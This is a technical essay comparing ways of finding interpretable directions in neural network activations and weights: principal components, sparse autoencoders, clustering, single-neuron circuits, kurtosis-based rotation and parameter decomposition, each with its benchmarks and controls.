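Suppose two uncorrelated features have unit variance and directions 60 degrees apart. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the sum and the difference of the two directions, with variances of $1 + \cos 60^\circ = 1.5$ and $1 - \cos 60^\circ = 0.5$. The first component lies 30 degrees from both features, and its score has a correlation of 0.71 with each, so the inputs that score highest on it will reflect a mixture of the two. The two eigenvalues are far apart, so new samples would give the same components, and a ranking based on them can pass a stability test even though neither component is a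 feature.

Making one feature stronger only partly solves the problem. If the variance of the first feature rises to 4, the first component moves to within 7 degrees of $f_1$. But the second component has to be orthogonal to the first, which puts it 37 degrees from $f_2$. However strong the first feature becomes, the second component never gets closer to $f_2$ than 30 degrees.

Superposition adds another problem because there can be far more features than components, as with the singular vectors of GPT-2. To simulate superposition, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. If all the features are equally strong, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that the first component holds about 1.4% of the variance, only slightly more than the average of 1%. Each feature contributes just 0.03%,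 so every component must mix many features.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

PCA uses only variances and covariances. An SAE also uses the fact that most features are inactive on most inputs. When only the first feature is active, the activation lies along $f_1$, and enough such inputs reveal the direction.

In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into coefficients $c$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

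$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat x = M^\top c.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each row of $M$ is one direction in the dictionary, and there can be more rows than neurons. The bias $b$ suppresses weak responses. In the 60-degree example, $f_1$ alone has a dot product of 0.5 with $f_2$, and a bias of −0.5 keeps the second coefficient at zero, though it also weakens that coefficient when the second feature really is active. Training minimises

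$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_k c_k,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The rows of $M$ have unit length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

Without ReLU and the penalty, nothing in the method favours features over principal components. *Position* (2025) notes that PCA minimises the reconstruction error when the encoder and decoder are both linear. For an activation equal to $f_1$, the penalty (counting absolute values) is 1 if the dictionary contains the features and 1.37 if it contains the two principal components. When both features are active at strength 1, the penalty is lower with the components, at 1.73 compared with 2. If the features are active independently, the feature dictionary has the lower average penalty as long as each feature is active less than about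 73% of the time.

The dictionary with the lowest sparsity penalty has three directions, one for each of the two features and one for their sum. An SAE may therefore learn a frequent combination as if it were a separate feature. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, lists this among the known problems with sparsity. Another is feature absorption, in which a direction for words that start with S, for example, fails to activate on a few such words because more specific directions activate instead.

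### Sparse features and principal components

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with principal components, ICA directions, neurons and random directions in Pythia-70M, a small language model. For each direction, GPT-4 described what five highly activating text fragments had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activations on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones. Each direction's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and the researchers averaged the scores over 150 directions of each kind.

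SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. Their lead shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE had almost no advantage in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late features may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown. Scoring only on random fragments lowered all the scores, but the SAE still led, especially in early layers.

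They also checked which statistics of a feature's activations predict its score. The correlation was 0.02 for variance, 0.20 for skewness and 0.15 for kurtosis, which measures how much rare, extreme values dominate a distribution. (The figures for skewness and kurtosis are slightly different in the paper's text.) Variance was therefore useless for predicting readability, at least among directions that an SAE had already selected for sparsity.

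"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" ran a causal test on Pythia-410M using the indirect object task. It replaced the activations along chosen directions with those from a prompt containing a different name, and measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for that prompt. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features needed fewer replacements and a smaller total change than principal components to get equally close. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so a wider choice of directions can't explain it. However, a full set of principal components reproduces the activations exactly, while an SAE loses some information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the perplexity from 25 to 40.

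The more recent *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares reconstruction directly, giving each method 64 coefficients per token, not counting the first principal component. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 components for every token, while adaptive PCA picks the 64 with the largest squared values for each token. The table shows the share of variance each method fails to reconstruct in five of the nine models.

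| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66% | 53% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 44% | 21% |

Adaptive PCA chooses directions separately for each token, as the SAE does. In Llama, this reduces error by 11 percentage points compared with ordinary PCA, and using the SAE's dictionary reduces it by another 34. We would expect this further reduction under superposition, but a larger dictionary also gives more ways to fit each activation, even if its directions are meaningless.

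### Random and untrained baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs can score well without finding meaningful directions. They used artificial data with 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active in each example. When the features differed in frequency, as they do in real models, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, recovered 43%.

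They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. One baseline froze the decoder's directions, another froze the encoder, and a third used a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
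| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

For the third measure, Karvonen and colleagues report 0.65 when the probe uses single coordinates of the residual stream in the same layer. If the settings are comparable, the baselines' advantage over single coordinates is more than half as large as the trained SAE's.

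However, the soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to the starting one. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random vector typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with a given direction, so this decoder had plenty of room to learn, and the fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control.

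An SAE's activations are zero on most tokens whichever directions it uses, while a principal component is active on nearly all of them. This sparsity may make SAE features easier to describe. Cunningham and colleagues report that a related concern didn't explain their result, but the later benchmarks would be more useful if they also scored principal components with equally sparse activations.

An untrained model is another useful control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on randomly initialised Pythia models often score about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs trained on the trained models. Even a random network passes on information about which word it received, and an SAE can turn that into readable features, so a high score doesn't show that the model learned the feature during training.

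The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed, as the earlier comparison of retrained dictionaries showed. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than older SAEs with a sparsity penalty, even at equal sparsity, although TopK recovered the most features in the artificial data. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable features mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. PCA has no random seed, so it is more reproducible, but in the 60-degree example it would return the same two mixtures every time.

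### Clusters of activations in image networks and the brain

Clustering is another alternative to choosing directions by variance, besides sparse dictionaries. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped the activation vectors of many images with k-means and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. Unlike principal components, these centres need not be orthogonal and can outnumber the neurons.

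Their interpretability index is the average similarity, as measured by a second image network, between the five images that most activate a direction. To validate it, they tested whether the same similarity measure could predict choices people had made earlier about which of two images strongly activates a given neuron. It did so fairly well in the early layers of an ImageNet classifier, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, but less well in later layers. They therefore studied an early layer of 256 neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

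Cluster centres scored higher than neurons, PCA, ICA, non-negative matrix factorisation and an SAE. Their mean index was −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE. The units are arbitrary, so we can use the scores to rank the methods but not to tell whether a person would notice the difference. Clusters also did better than neurons in the simulated version of the choice task. The advantage was greatest when the simulation compared images by colour and smallest when it compared them by category.

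The index probably favours k-means, because k-means groups images with similar activations and the index measures whether the top images are similar. Klindt and colleagues also found the gap between clusters and neurons in an untrained network, so the gap doesn't depend on what the network learned. Training did shift what the directions respond to, from simple properties such as colour towards the category of the image.

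They also summed pairs of neurons. Most sums were less interpretable than the more interpretable neuron in the pair, but a good fraction were more interpretable, including some pairs whose activations were uncorrelated. Because PCA combines neurons that vary together, it would not be expected to combine those uncorrelated pairs.

The same analysis gave similar results for the visual cortex. In recordings from 449 sites in macaque monkeys that saw 1,379 images, clusters picked out faces, round objects and written characters. In brain scans of eight people, clusters matched better across people and sessions than single voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain). Some of this improvement is expected, because pooling many noisy voxels cancels part of the noise. Leading principal components also pool voxels, so they would be a good comparison.

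### Circuits made of single neurons

The case for learned directions assumes that single neurons are poor units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute this for the neurons inside MLP layers in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They tested subject–verb agreement, in which a model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", by measuring the difference between the two verbs' logits.

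For a candidate circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its mean and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average logit difference with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is the average for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average with all units set to their means. A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness uses the same formula after setting the circuit's own units to their means. Its ideal value is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task.

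Units were ranked by the change in their activation between a singular and a plural version of the sentence, multiplied by the gradient of the logit difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. The results for two Gemma 2 models support the same conclusion.

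Two choices made the difference. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after its second matrix. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and needed about a hundredth as many units as with the output coordinates. They also replaced the usual gradient method, which averages over several steps, with one that treats the nonlinearities as fixed multipliers and needs a single backward pass. With the older gradient method, neurons were still somewhat less efficient than SAE features.

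The output coordinates serve as a partial control for arbitrary axes, since no nonlinearity singles them out. Randomly rotating the MLP activations would be a better control because it would keep the number of dimensions the same. The study doesn't include principal components. It tests agreement, a simple task, on templated sentences, so other behaviours may require more neurons.

A second task tested individual neurons. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The ranking produced 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the top prediction as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the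 model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, scaling one neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

These interventions are good evidence that single neurons can have specific effects. They are weaker evidence of how readable a typical neuron in a circuit is, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Still, using neurons requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error.

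### Rotating neurons towards a few words

A neuron can matter to the output and still mix several concepts. ROTATE, the method from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* that rotates a neuron's weight vector $w$ towards a few tokens, replaces variance with kurtosis, calculated over the scores $z$ that a direction $v$ gives to the tokens in the vocabulary. Normally distributed scores have a kurtosis of 3. A direction that raised 50 tokens out of 50,000 by the same amount and left the rest alone would have a kurtosis of about 1,000. The method minimises

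$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the kurtosis term. Each of the 50 searches per weight vector hides the tokens responsible for the earlier peaks. The rotation is technically a reflection, and a reflection can turn $w$ into any vector of the same length. The only thing that ties the result to the neuron is therefore the cosine term.

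One argument for kurtosis is that it is high in neurons that an earlier study had identified as representing a single concept. Their median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B. The argument is partly circular, because those neurons first stood out for their clear word lists.

The tests on newly written sentences are more informative. Each test used 40 sentences that matched a direction's description and 40 that did not, and the direction passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more. The baseline used the SAE features closest to the neuron's weights, and the table gives results for the better of two ways of describing them. Coverage measures how much of the neuron's activation range the descriptions explain.

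| Model and layer | Passed, ROTATE | Passed, SAE | Passed, random | Coverage, ROTATE | Coverage, SAE | Coverage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

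ROTATE leads in every row, but more than half of its directions failed in Gemma, and the SAEs were not trained to split weight vectors. An ICA routine that also searches for high kurtosis did no better than chance in Gemma, so the kurtosis criterion isn't enough without a suitable search method.

Deleting a direction from the neuron's weights selectively reduced the neuron's response to matching inputs. Much of this follows from algebra, as with the fire vector in GPT-2, because deleting a direction changes the response most for inputs that lie along it. The method found the same directions from different random starts, which is an advantage over SAEs. The main tests covered 100 neurons in each of four layers, chosen because their weights line up well with the vocabulary. The method would find little in a neuron whose role is unrelated to particular words.

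### Splitting weights by what the model can do without

Parameter decomposition applies a causal criterion to the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the AI company Goodfire, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

and compare this to an SVD with more pieces than the matrix's rank. The pieces need not be orthogonal, so they could read two features 60 degrees apart separately. A remainder term makes up any difference from the original matrix.

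While learning the pieces, the method trains a second network to estimate each piece's importance at each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these importances towards zero, but the model's output has to stay the same when pieces with zero importance are shrunk by any amount, in any combination. An adversarial search looks for the combination that changes the output most.

The three-neuron layer shows why the adversary is needed. In that layer, removing neurons B and C together does less harm than removing B alone, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts at once could miss such a pair. An adversary would remove only one of them. Testing against an adversary is much stricter than the single ablations in most of the earlier studies.

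If two features are 60 degrees apart, the piece that detects the second still responds at half strength when only the first is present. The method can count that piece as unimportant only if later nonlinearities filter out the response. Its results therefore depend on how the rest of the network processes a signal, which an SVD of one matrix cannot take into account.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and compared the pieces with transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer computes. The pieces were about as interpretable as the transcoders' features, reproduced the model's behaviour better at a given sparsity, and were less prone to splitting one feature into several. Some pieces in attention layers spanned several heads, so a separate SVD of each head would have divided them. The researchers also used the pieces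 to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons, which was a small but direct test of whether they had understood the pieces.

Llama 3.1 8B is about 120 times larger than this model, and training the pieces, the importance network and the adversary takes far more compute than an SVD. Training also starts from a random initialisation, so anyone who wants to rank the pieces should first repeat it with other seeds and check which pieces reappear.
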